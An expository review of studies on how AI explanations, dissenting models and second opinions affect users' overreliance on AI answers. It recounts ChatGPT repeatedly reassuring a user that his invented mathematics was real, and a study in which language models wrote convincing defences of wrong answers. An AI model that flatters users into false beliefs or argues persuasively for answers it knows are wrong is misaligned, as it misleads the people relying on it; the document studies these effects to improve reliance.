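# Critical and Adversarial AI Explanations and Their Effect on User Overreliance

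## Explanations, critics and the measurement of overreliance

AI systems that answer questions or recommend decisions usually attach support to their output, such as highlighted words, a paragraph of reasons or a worked calculation. Designers include this support partly so that people can catch mistakes, but people often accept the mistakes anyway, which researchers call overreliance. One proposed remedy is to also show users criticism of the output, from a second AI system, another person or the same system arguing the other side.

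In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, asked OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT a question about pi. Within days he believed that their exchanges had produced a new mathematics in which numbers change over time. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a magazine feature that quotes the chats at length, reports that on 13 May he asked whether the chatbot was stuck in a role-playing loop. It replied with a defence several paragraphs long, denying any role-playing and calling the theory real but new. Brooks had left high school early and had no training in computer science, so he could judge the defence by little more than how convincing it sounded. He accepted it, and two days later he was writing to police and intelligence agencies to warn them that he could break modern encryption. According to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, he asked ChatGPT for a reality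 check more than 50 times and got reassurance every time.

Brooks also consulted Gemini, Google's chatbot, twice. The first time, his prompts were leading, and Gemini compared him to Einstein, on the condition that the theory worked. Days later, on 24 May, he described the matter neutrally, as a hypothetical, and Gemini replied that the odds of such a discovery were close to zero. He spent half an hour copying each chatbot's arguments into the other, and by the end he had given up the belief. Michigan Public (2026) reports the same turning point but adds that he had already begun to doubt the theory before Gemini's criticism, because the experts he wrote to did not answer.

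The case raises the question of whether criticism of an AI system's answer helps people decide better or only makes them more doubtful in general. It also raises the question of whether the critic's apparent sincerity matters. Gemini's verdict changed with Brooks's phrasing, so he could reasonably have wondered whether it held either view. People might have a similar doubt about a colleague who argues the other side because the chair told her to.

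### Two kinds of explanation

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, names two common kinds of explanation. One highlights the words or word fragments (tokens) that contributed most to the system's output. If the system labels a health claim false, for example, it might highlight "cures" and "overnight". The other is a rationale, which justifies the output in ordinary prose.

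Highlighting is a claim about which words affected the model's output, and it leaves the reader to work out why those words should count. A rationale is mostly a claim about the world, so it can be sound and still reveal nothing about the model. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out that a rationale gives evidence for the answer and need not reflect how the system arrived at it.

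A written explanation can also contradict itself, which gives a critic something to point to. In one of the wrong answers that Kim and colleagues showed to participants, the text states that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. It then gives Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, so anyone who divides the two figures can see that the share is just under half. Highlighted words don't give a critic this kind of contradiction to point to, so a critic of highlighting has to argue that the words are irrelevant or that the model did not really use them.

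### Who criticises, and what

A critic is any human or AI source that argues against an answer or its explanation. Critics differ in who they are, what they argue against and whether someone assigned them their side.

| Form | Who speaks | What it argues against | Where its side comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissenting explanation | a second AI model | the first model's answer | the second model's own prediction |
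| Two-sided explanation | the system that gives the answer | each possible answer in turn | the format, which calls for both sides |
| Challenge fitted to the user | an AI system | the user's own view | the user's answer or level of trust |
| Critique | a person or an AI system | the answer or its explanation | the task of finding faults |
| Debate | two AI systems, before a judge | each other's answer | assignment |
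| Devil's advocate | a person or an AI system | the prevailing view | assignment |
| Minority dissent | one or a few members of a group | the majority's view | usually the members' own opinion |

It matters whether a critique targets the AI's answer or its explanation. An argument for another answer gives the user a reason to switch. An attack on the explanation only removes a reason to accept the current answer, which may still be right, since a system can reach a correct prediction and explain it badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, mentions work that for this reason pairs both right and wrong answers with both right and wrong explanations. A user who rejects every answer that has a flawed explanation will reject some correct answers.

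Some critiques challenge the user's own view rather than the AI system's answer, and these may support the AI. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tests explanations of this sort, which address the mistake a person is likely to make. If the user was about to reject a correct answer from the AI, a good challenge makes her more likely to accept it.

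A challenge to an AI's answer can come from another person, as in *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), which adds second opinions from human peers to an AI recommendation, or from a second model, as in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023). Users can also ask the original system to criticise itself. Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT and then repeat the tasks with suggested follow-up prompts, including one that asked why the answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 repeated tasks, the person submitted the same answer. This is weak evidence about self-criticism because the sample is small and some prompts only asked for more detail, but it gives no sign that a follow-up prompt is enough to reduce overreliance.

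Assigned dissent is disagreement that someone argues because a role requires it, while genuine dissent comes from someone who holds the view. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) used assigned dissent by giving an AI system the role of devil's advocate. Debate also uses assigned dissent, since each of the two AI systems is given a side. Researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an assigned answer and the judge may question it. A second model with a different prediction is harder to classify, because nobody told it what to conclude but it is unclear whether it believes anything.

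Perceived sincerity is how far the audience believes that the critic holds the view it argues, which may not match whether the critic was assigned that view. Kim and colleagues produced their explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They report that these explanations were similar in nature to what ChatGPT writes when simply asked the question. If this holds generally, the wording will give readers little help in judging sincerity, and they will have to rely on what they are told about the source. Psychologists have tested the effect of sincerity mainly on human groups.

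### Reliance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Overreliance is accepting an AI system's wrong answers, measured as the share of its wrong answers that users accept. Underreliance is rejecting its right answers, measured as the share of its right answers that users reject. Appropriate reliance is accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones.

The think-aloud study by Kim and colleagues, which had 16 participants, is a small example. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 tasks, and the participant's final answer matched it in 9 of them, so overreliance was 69%. The first answer was right in 34 tasks, and participants went against it in one, so underreliance was about 3%. Participants were about as confident when they had followed a wrong answer as when they had followed a right one, with average ratings of 6.15 and 5.97 on a seven-point scale.

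Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish reliance, which is a behavior, from confidence and trust, which are states of mind. They add that people also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, go further and describe trust as neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. For example, a clinician who is short of time may accept a recommendation she distrusts.

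In one experiment, *Contrastive Explanations* reports a weak correlation (0.22) between overreliance and a questionnaire scale that included questions about trust in the AI. The scale accounts for only about 5% of the variance in overreliance, so a critic that lowers people's trust ratings may barely change their decisions. Researchers still use stated attitudes, sometimes for good reason. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares a chatbot with a dashboard that contains no AI, and so asks people how willing they would be to rely on each one in later tasks. Their answers cannot show whether they would accept a wrong recommendation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends measuring objective performance and recovery from errors alongside confidence and trust.

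### How the two errors combine

In a task with two possible answers, rejecting one means choosing the other. If p is the share of cases in which the AI system is right, then

accuracy = p × (1 − underreliance) + (1 − p) × (1 − overreliance)

The first term counts the right answers the user keeps, and the second counts the wrong answers she overturns. This holds by definition, whatever people are thinking.

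The larger experiment by Kim and colleagues shows why both overreliance and underreliance need to be measured. Its 308 participants answered difficult yes-or-no questions with replies from a fictitious system called Theta, which was right half the time. When Theta answered without an explanation, participants agreed with 67.2% of its right answers and 78.2% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy was 44.5% (0.5 × 67.2 + 0.5 × 21.8). With an explanation, agreement rose to 78.2% and 82.8%, respectively. Overreliance therefore increased, but accuracy still rose to 47.7% because underreliance fell by more.

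A critic can produce the reverse. For example, a hypothetical critic might cut overreliance from 60% to 40% but raise underreliance from 10% to 20%.

| AI system's accuracy (p) | User's accuracy without critic | User's accuracy with critic | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.0% | 70.0% | +5.0 points |
| 66.7% | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0 |
| 80% | 80.0% | 76.0% | −4.0 points |
| 90% | 85.0% | 78.0% | −7.0 points |

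If p is the AI system's accuracy, the change in user accuracy is (1 − p) × 20 − p × 10 percentage points, which is positive when p is below two thirds and negative when it is above. This change does not depend on the starting levels of overreliance and underreliance. For any critic that cuts overreliance by a points and raises underreliance by b, the break-even AI accuracy is a / (a + b). A critic that cut overreliance by the same 20 points but raised underreliance by only 2 would improve user accuracy unless the AI system was right more than about 91% of the time.

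In *Beyond Recommender*, the devil's advocate reduced overreliance but increased underreliance, both when the AI performed well and when it performed poorly. A critic that helps with a weak system can therefore do harm after the system improves, if people keep reacting to the critic in the same way.

The main limit of the calculation is that users may not keep reacting in the same way. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people's reliance changes with the quality of the advice, so a and b from an experiment with a 50% system may not carry over to a 90% one. The break-even point also treats both errors as equally harmful. If accepting a wrong answer does four times the damage of rejecting a right one, the invented critic is worth having up to p = 80 / (80 + 10), or about 89%.

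Schoeffer and colleagues stress that accuracy alone can mislead in another way. Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time and the user cannot tell when it is wrong. If she is persuaded to accept 90% of its answers instead of 50%, her accuracy rises from 50% to 66%, even though she is no better at recognizing its errors.

Many experiments don't report enough data for these calculations. Of the 22 in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 report overreliance and 8 report underreliance under those names, though some of the others capture underreliance with a different measure. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) has a cleaner design because it scores overreliance and underreliance separately. It compares a recommendation, an explanation alone and evidence organised around the user's own hypotheses.

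### Disputes over measurement

Researchers disagree on what counts as overreliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) restricts it to cases in which the user first gives the right answer, then sees wrong advice and switches. The argument is that when a user's first answer already matches the AI's, the final answer cannot show whether the user relied on the AI. Two measures go with this definition. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that people keep against wrong advice, and relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that they replace with right advice.

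The objection applies to Kim and colleagues' figures. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right unaided, so most people would have picked the wrong answer without the AI. Some of the 78.2% agreement with Theta's wrong answers is surely coincidence. The comparison between answers with and without explanations is still valid, because the researchers randomised which questions came with which kind of reply, but the 78.2% figure alone is hard to interpret.

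Schoeffer and colleagues note that asking people for a first answer may anchor them on their initial guess, and that many real decisions have no such step. *Does More Advice Help?* shows the AI recommendation at the outset for the second reason. The timing of the measurement can also change the result. One of Kim and colleagues' participants had to work out how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled at each square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. The participant at first judged its answer correct, but then checked sources and submitted the right number. The final measurement therefore recorded no overreliance, although one taken before the participant checked sources would have.

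Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments into three views of reliance. Ten use the broad definition, ten use the narrower measures, and two ask whether the AI's influence on the decision was beneficial or detrimental. The terms conflict, so switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one counts as correct AI reliance under the narrower measures but as "beneficial over-reliance" under the view based on influence.

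Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reject judging reliance by the outcome of each case. Suppose an AI system is right nine times in ten and the user cannot tell when it is wrong. Her best policy is to accept every recommendation, yet the usual measure would put her overreliance at 100% because she accepts every wrong one. The paper defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from her own judgment, and calls it excessive only if it exceeds the level a rational decision-maker with the same information would choose.

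They then split the shortfall in performance in two. Let R be the rational decision-maker's expected score, B the participants' actual score and Rᵐ the best score open to someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants do. R − Rᵐ is the loss from relying too much or too little overall, and Rᵐ − B is the loss from following the AI in the wrong cases. (They divide both by the most that combining human and AI could add over the better of the two alone.)

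A critic can make people reject more answers in general, or it can help them see which answers to reject. The invented critic above did both, lowering overall acceptance and widening the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers from 30 points to 40. With an 80% accurate system, the drop in acceptance outweighed the wider gap, so people made worse decisions even though they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

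All of these measures require answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, is often partly correct or a matter of judgement. Nobody can assign a value of p to advice about whether to leave a marriage, for example. Most of the experimental evidence comes from questions with known correct answers.

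## Why explanations can increase agreement with wrong AI advice

When Kim and colleagues added explanations to Theta's answers, people agreed more often with both the right answers and the wrong ones. The explanation of a wrong answer usually contains a false step or leaves something out, which a careful reader could catch. But a user who reads a plausible reason either checks it, for example by dividing one population figure by the other, or accepts the answer without checking.

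In a study by Kim and colleagues, participants could respond to each reply from Theta, the AI system, by writing a follow-up question or selecting a statement that they were satisfied. They wrote a question after 65.3% of wrong answers given without an explanation, but after only 27.6% of those given with one. When a wrong answer came with an explanation, they were also more confident in their own final answer (5.47 against 4.92 on a seven-point scale). They spent only about ten seconds longer on the task, although the explanations were paragraphs of up to 180 words. Many of them seem to have read the explanation instead of thinking about the question.

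### Competence, effort and verification

Researchers disagree about why people stop. One view is that people take an explanation as a sign of competence. They assume that a system that can give reasons probably knows the answer, whatever the reasons are. Kim and colleagues cite psychology research in which people found explanations compelling even when the explanations had little content. They argue that readers who lack time or expertise rely on superficial features such as fluency, and language models write very fluently. Some of their own data fit this view. In the large experiment, 28 participants wrote that they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, so they treated a missing explanation as a warning sign. In the think-aloud study, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's text at least partly described how it had reached its answer.

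Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, emphasize effort. A user can do the task herself, check the AI's answer using the explanation, or accept the answer unchecked. Accepting takes almost no effort but risks a mistake. She will check only if the explanation makes checking much easier than doing the task, or if she has enough to lose from a mistake. If checking a paragraph-long explanation takes as long as solving the problem, the explanation gives her no reason to change what she does.

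*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This is similar to the effort account but stricter. Higher pay may make someone work harder, but she still can't verify an answer from an explanation that lacks the necessary facts. If an explanation highlights "cures" and "overnight" in a health claim, studying those words longer won't show a reader whether the claim is false. Fok's argument is a synthesis of earlier studies, and he adds that most tasks do not allow easy verification with any kind of explanation.

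Effort and verifiability can explain why an explanation might fail to help, but not, by themselves, why people would accept more wrong answers than they would with no explanation. Something like the competence cue seems necessary to explain that increase. The accounts are compatible, since a user might take fluency as a sign of competence because checking is hard.

### Reviews, exam questions and mazes

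Much of the early evidence for explanations came from experiments in which the AI was far more accurate than the people using it, so people could become more accurate just by agreeing with it more often. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for 50 book reviews, and answering 20 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which tests logical reasoning. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions.

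Some participants saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a sentence or two of human-written argument for the LSAT. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time with the recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the recommended answer.

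Overall accuracy was nearly the same with and without explanations, but on the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the recommended answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Everyone in this comparison also saw the AI's confidence score, so adding an explanation to an answer shown without a score could have a different effect.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations made people about 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest this happened because most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, and because participants learned the right answer after every item. They may have learned to ignore the AI after seeing it fail on easy reviews. One participant reported that they stopped following its advice after two errors.

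The researchers also coded a sample of participants' descriptions of how they used the AI. Only 17 people said they used the explanation to check the AI's reasoning, while 29 said they used the highlights to skim the text faster. Highlights can save people effort without leading them to check the AI more.

Vasconcelos and colleagues chose a task in which they could make the AI's suggestions very easy to check. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted line from the start to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

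In the first study, of 340 people, the line had no detectable effect on overreliance in easy mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). In hard mazes (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance and increased accuracy. The estimated differences, which come from a statistical model and are not percentages, were 1.74 for hard mazes (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 for medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08), so a smaller benefit in medium mazes is quite possible.

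The second study is better evidence for the effort account because it kept the information the same and changed only how much work it took to check the AI's path. Participants got the path as written directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. Overreliance was higher than with the highlighted line, and no different from overreliance with no explanation. In another study, raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, so people could check more when they had a reason to. In an exploratory version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, but there were only 15 participants, who each saw three wrong suggestions.

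| Task | What the explanation showed | What a check required | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | highlighted words | reading the review anyway | higher |
| LSAT questions | a short argument | reasoning much like the task's own | higher |
| Hard mazes | a highlighted path | looking for a crossed wall | lower |
| Hard mazes | written directions | tracing each turn by hand | no clear change |

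(The comparison is with a recommendation and confidence score for the reviews and LSAT, and with a bare suggestion for the mazes.)

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that Bansal and colleagues found no benefit because judging a review was too easy to need help, while the LSAT arguments were too complicated to check. That is plausible, but it probably matters more that the path in a maze showed whether the AI's exit was right. The exit was right if the path crossed no walls and wrong otherwise. Highlighted words in a beer review are much weaker evidence, because the reviewer may praise the smell and hate the taste. The maze explanations were also always accurate about the path, which the researchers acknowledge real systems do not guarantee. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos notes that developers have few techniques for producing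 explanations that take much less work to check than doing the task itself.

The effort account does not explain why hard-to-check directions did not increase overreliance in the mazes, while highlights and arguments did increase it on beer reviews and the LSAT. One possible reason is that Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately removed cues that might raise trust, calling the system only "the AI" and its answers "suggestions", whereas Bansal and colleagues named theirs Marvin. Another is that a list of turns sounds less expert than a well-written argument. Nobody has separated these differences experimentally, so the competence cue is only a reasonable guess here.

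### Sources, contradictions and evidence

Kim and colleagues' experiment is closer to how people now use chatbots. Besides varying the explanation, it added three links to web pages to some of Theta's replies. Theta answered correctly 50% of the time, and the accuracy column below applies to that rate.

| Theta's reply | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
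| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources increased agreement with both. By the break-even calculation, sources alone give the best accuracy when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. If the AI were more accurate than that and people reacted the same way, they would do better with the explanation included, although they would also accept more of the AI's mistakes.

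Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer in 37.0% of cases, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. Some of that gap may be due to differences between people who click on links and people who don't. Even among those who opened a source, most answers were wrong, although the pages were real and mostly accurate. Finding the relevant sentence on a page and comparing it with a confidently worded paragraph takes more work than opening the page.

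Kim and colleagues found that participants usually agreed with wrong answers even when the explanation contradicted itself, an error that should be easier to catch because the reader needs no other information. Three of Theta's 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In the Brazil example, the figures refuted the claim. Another reply said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. Participants agreed with the self-contradictory replies 69.7% of the time and with the consistent ones 83.3% of the time. The researchers did not plant the contradictions, so the comparison is between different questions, and something else about those three questions may explain part of the difference.

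Warren and colleagues made evidence much easier to reach. Their 208 participants each assessed eight factual claims using a language model's verdict, a certainty score and two evidence documents that opened in the same window. One group also received an explanation of the verdict. Another received an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where passages of evidence agreed or conflicted, and a control group received no explanation. Only three people never opened a document, but explanations partly replaced reading. In the control group, 83% opened every document, compared with 57% of the group with verdict explanations and 55% of the group with uncertainty explanations.

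Even so, the explanations had no significant effect on reliance. People accepted wrong verdicts in 39.5% of cases with a verdict explanation, 32.1% with an uncertainty explanation and 35.5% with neither. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations that quote the evidence make it easier to notice when the system has misread it, and one participant described spotting errors in the AI's logic this way.

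This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that evidence cancels the harm, because the experiment had no group without the evidence. The researchers chose a sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed an increase as small as the one Kim and colleagues found (about five points). Participants also chose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, so those who doubted the prediction could reject it without committing to the opposite answer. That makes rejection easier than in a yes-or-no task, so the overreliance rates are not comparable with Theta's.

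### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

Readers could use the quality of an explanation to spot wrong answers if those answers came with noticeably worse explanations. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, tested how well language models can defend a wrong answer. For 500 common-sense questions, they picked a second-best answer, only slightly worse than the correct one, and told three models to convince an audience that it was definitely correct. For a question about what the government sometimes has too much of, one model argued for "trouble" by describing how problems can impede progress.

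Annotators rated how convincing each answer was, on a scale from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanation. With GPT-4's explanations, the average rose from 2.96 to 3.53. The annotators also rated those explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so the explanations evidently made wrong answers more convincing without obvious falsehoods. Another model classified 79% of GPT-4's explanations as selecting evidence for the wrong answer and 90% as making the other options look worse.

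These effect sizes may be unreliable. Explanations from the other two models, Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo, raised the ratings by only 0.06 and 0.10. The ratings before any explanation ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 across the three sets of annotations, although the answers were the same, and that spread is larger than any of the effects. All three models moved ratings in the same direction, but they are old and were instructed to persuade, and the study measured ratings rather than decisions.

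Kim and colleagues' experiment used a newer model and a milder prompt, which asked only why the given answer was correct. When responses included no sources, participants rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 out of 7 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. On these deliberately difficult questions, how good an explanation seemed did not help readers judge whether to believe it.

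### Where a critic could intervene

A critic can supply the reason for doubt that the user didn't find. In the Brazil example, it could do the division for her. Kim and colleagues propose similar software that detects and highlights contradictions, but they did not test it. But when the AI's answer to a yes-or-no question is right, an argument against it is an argument for the wrong answer, and language models can write such arguments convincingly. A critic that must always object will sometimes have to argue for a wrong answer, as Ajwani and colleagues told their models to do.

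A bad objection does more damage when the user can't easily check it. If a critic wrongly claims that a sum is off, she can redo it in a few seconds and keep her answer, but she may be unable to tell whether a legal argument really overlooks an exception, and then the critic's fluency can mislead her just as the explanation's did. The most useful critic would therefore make checking easier, as the blue line did in the maze. The maze's designers knew where every wall was, though, while a critic of a real system has to find the faulty step itself. It may still help by directing the user to the right place to look, even if it is sometimes wrong about what she will find there.

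Criticism can also lower users' trust in the AI overall without helping them see which answers are wrong. Bansal and colleagues tested a version of their system that highlighted words for the opposite verdict whenever the AI's confidence was below its median. People agreed less with the AI on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The AI was right on 18 of those 25 reviews, so criticism would improve accuracy on them only if it reduced overreliance by more than 2.6 times as many percentage points as it increased underreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a similar trade-off for interfaces that force people to think before they see the AI's explanation. These interfaces reduced acceptance of wrong answers, but also of right ones.

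## Showing the explanation of a second model that disagrees

Developers can train a second AI model separately and show its output when its prediction differs from the first model's. The second model can then criticise some answers without having to object to all of them.

The main experiment on this idea is in *Dissenting Explanations*, by Omer Reingold, Judy Hanwen Shen and Aditi Talati. They treat an explanation as an argument for a prediction, and compare the user to a judge who should hear both sides. Suppose two classifiers, f and g, each assign an input x to a category, and e(f, x) and e(g, x) are the explanations of their predictions. Then e(g, x) is a dissenting explanation for e(f, x) if f(x) ≠ g(x).

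The definition doesn't require g to be right, or its explanation to respond to f's explanation. If f classifies a hotel review as fake because of the word "luxury", g's explanation may highlight "carpet" as a sign that the review is genuine and leave out "luxury". The user then has two separate explanations to weigh.

### How two accurate models can disagree

Two models of similar accuracy disagree when they make different mistakes. The share of inputs on which they disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. For example, if each model is wrong on 13 out of 100 reviews, they can disagree on anywhere from 0 reviews (if they make the same mistakes) to 26 (if their mistakes never overlap).

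Reingold and colleagues' first model, a linear support vector machine, gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Their second, a small neural network, can also respond to combinations of words. Both learned from the same reviews. The first was right 87% of the time and the second 79%, so they could have disagreed on up to 34% of the test reviews, but they disagreed on 10% (32 reviews).

### The hotel-review experiment

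Participants had to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. The reviews came from a collection of 1,600 about Chicago hotels, half from TripAdvisor and half written by paid online workers who had seen only the hotel's name and website. The researchers wanted a task in which highlighted words can support an answer but can't prove it, unlike the highlighted path through a maze, which can.

Each of the 178 participants judged the same 20 reviews and saw the first model's prediction for each. The researchers chose reviews on which the two models disagreed. The first model was wrong on 8 of them, so the second model's explanations supported the wrong answer on the other 12. The researchers warned all participants that the predictions could be wrong, gave them tips for spotting fakes and offered a bonus for getting more than half right. They randomly assigned participants to four groups of about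 45.

| Group | What participants saw besides the first model's prediction |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | nothing |
| One explanation | highlighted words that supported the prediction |
| Dissenting explanation | the same words, then the second model's opposite prediction and its supporting words |
| Both sides from one model | the first model's words for and against its own prediction |

People who saw the dissenting explanation accepted fewer of the eight wrong predictions than people who saw only one explanation (p < 0.001). Accuracy over the 20 reviews did not differ significantly between the groups. The group that saw dissenting explanations trusted the AI's suggestions least, and many of its members wrote that they distrusted the suggestions.

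The researchers had also expected a single explanation to increase overreliance compared with the prediction alone, but they found no increase. This differs from the results of Bansal and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues. However, with about 45 people per group and eight wrong predictions each, the experiment could easily have missed an increase as small as the one Kim and colleagues found.

Another 45 people later judged the reviews without any AI. They were right 61% of the time, and their answers matched the first model's only slightly more often than chance (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.115). Kappa was 0.34 in the group with one explanation, but close to the unaided level in the group with dissenting explanations. That group's answers differed significantly from the unaided group's on only one of the 20 reviews. The two models' influence apparently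 cancelled out, and participants judged the reviews for themselves.

### One model or two

The most important comparison group saw words supporting both sides, all from one model. Reingold and colleagues included this group to check whether any extra information or mental effort would have the same effect as a second model. Its members accepted significantly more of the wrong predictions than people who saw two models (p = 0.009), so seeing some contrary evidence is not enough to explain the reduction. The researchers conclude that people react differently to contrary evidence when another model supplies it.

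That may be right, but the two displays also differed in content. In the one-model display, the opposing evidence had already counted towards the model's decision and been outweighed. When the researchers checked 320 test reviews, the combined weights of the highlighted words contradicted the model's decision in only 3% of them, so a reader who tallied the colours would often reach the model's answer. The second model's highlighted words supported the opposite answer and appeared in a separate copy of the review. A few participants said they followed whichever paragraph had more highlighting.

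The wording differed too. In the two-model display, a sentence announced that another model predicted the opposite, while the one-model display gave a single verdict. No group saw the second model's verdict without its highlighted words. So the experiment can't show whether the dissenting explanation did anything, or whether the bare news of a disagreement would have been enough. (Another possibility is that people read the second model's disagreement as more sincere.)

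Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, studied disagreement within one system. Their 240 participants judged whether the asking price of a used car was reasonable. GPT-5.1 assessed each car from its photographs, from its specifications and from both together. All participants saw the combined assessment, and half also saw the photograph-only and specification-only assessments.

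When the partial verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. People accepted 53.8% of the wrong combined verdicts without seeing the partial ones and 53.3% when they saw them. When the partial verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of wrong combined verdicts from 62.5% to 75.0% and of right ones from 70.8% to 80.0%. The researchers had picked cars for which the combined verdict was right 75% of the time in both situations, so people had no good reason to accept it more often when the partial verdicts agreed.

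This fits the idea that people discount contrary evidence from within a single system. However, whenever the partial verdicts conflicted, one of them matched the combined verdict, so participants saw two verdicts against one. Mishra and colleagues also didn't record whether participants looked at the partial verdicts, and some may have missed the conflict.

### Second opinions without reasons

If a contrary verdict alone is enough to reduce overreliance, second opinions without explanations should reduce it too. Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin tested this in *Does More Advice Help?*, in three experiments where people judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right about 15 of them. The second opinions were one-word verdicts that other online workers had given without seeing the AI's answer.

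In the first experiment, of 428 people, every kind of second opinion lowered overreliance and raised underreliance. When the second opinions came from workers who agreed with the AI on about 77% of reviews, overreliance fell by 12.0 percentage points and underreliance rose by 6.1. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, together these changes imply a loss of about 1.6 points in accuracy, though the experiment found no significant change in accuracy. Both overreliance and underreliance changed more when the workers agreed with the AI only 30% of the time.

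The second experiment, with 516 people, used the same verdicts but told some participants that these came from another AI model, trained with a different algorithm. The stated source had no significant effect on reliance. In two of the four groups with second opinions, accuracy was significantly lower than with the AI alone.

These findings suggest that learning of a disagreement could account for much of the hotel review results. They don't show whether one model contradicting itself would have the same effect, because the disagreement came from a separate source, either another person or another model. To test that, an experiment would have to attribute the same contrary verdict, in the same words, either to the first model or to a second one, and none of these studies did.

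Lu and colleagues thought people might do better if they chose when to see a second opinion. In the third experiment, participants could request one with a button, but only about a third in each group ever did. Across all 336 participants, having the button raised underreliance and did not significantly reduce overreliance.

The results were better among the 31 people who asked for a second opinion at least once and whose second opinions came from workers who often agreed with the AI. Their overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people who had no button, and their underreliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was not significantly different (73% against 69%). This is weak evidence, because the analysis was exploratory and people who choose to ask may differ from their matches in ways that a questionnaire doesn't capture. The 31 people asked only slightly more often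 when the AI was wrong (51% of the time) than when it was right (47%).

### Why accuracy could fall

*Dissenting Explanations* reports lower overreliance with no significant drop in accuracy, but the choice of reviews made such a drop hard to detect. On the 20 reviews, the first model was right 60% of the time and unaided people were right 61% of the time, so someone who copied every prediction would have scored about the same as someone who ignored them all.

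On the full set of reviews the first model was wrong only about 13% of the time, instead of 40%. The researchers did not report underreliance, but the accounting identity gives a rough value for it. If accuracy stayed exactly the same while the model was right on 60% of cases, then each 10-point fall in overreliance came with a rise of about 6.7 points in underreliance (0.4 × 10 = 0.6 × 6.7). If people reacted in the same way to a model that is right 87% of the time, the change in accuracy would be

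0.13 × 10 − 0.87 × 6.7 ≈ −4.5 percentage points

This is only an illustration, since a non-significant difference in accuracy does not show that there is no difference, and people might treat a better model differently. It also assumes that the second model disagrees with every answer. In practice it would disagree on about one review in ten, and the first model is unusually likely to be wrong on those reviews. The first model's accuracy on those reviews is therefore the relevant figure.

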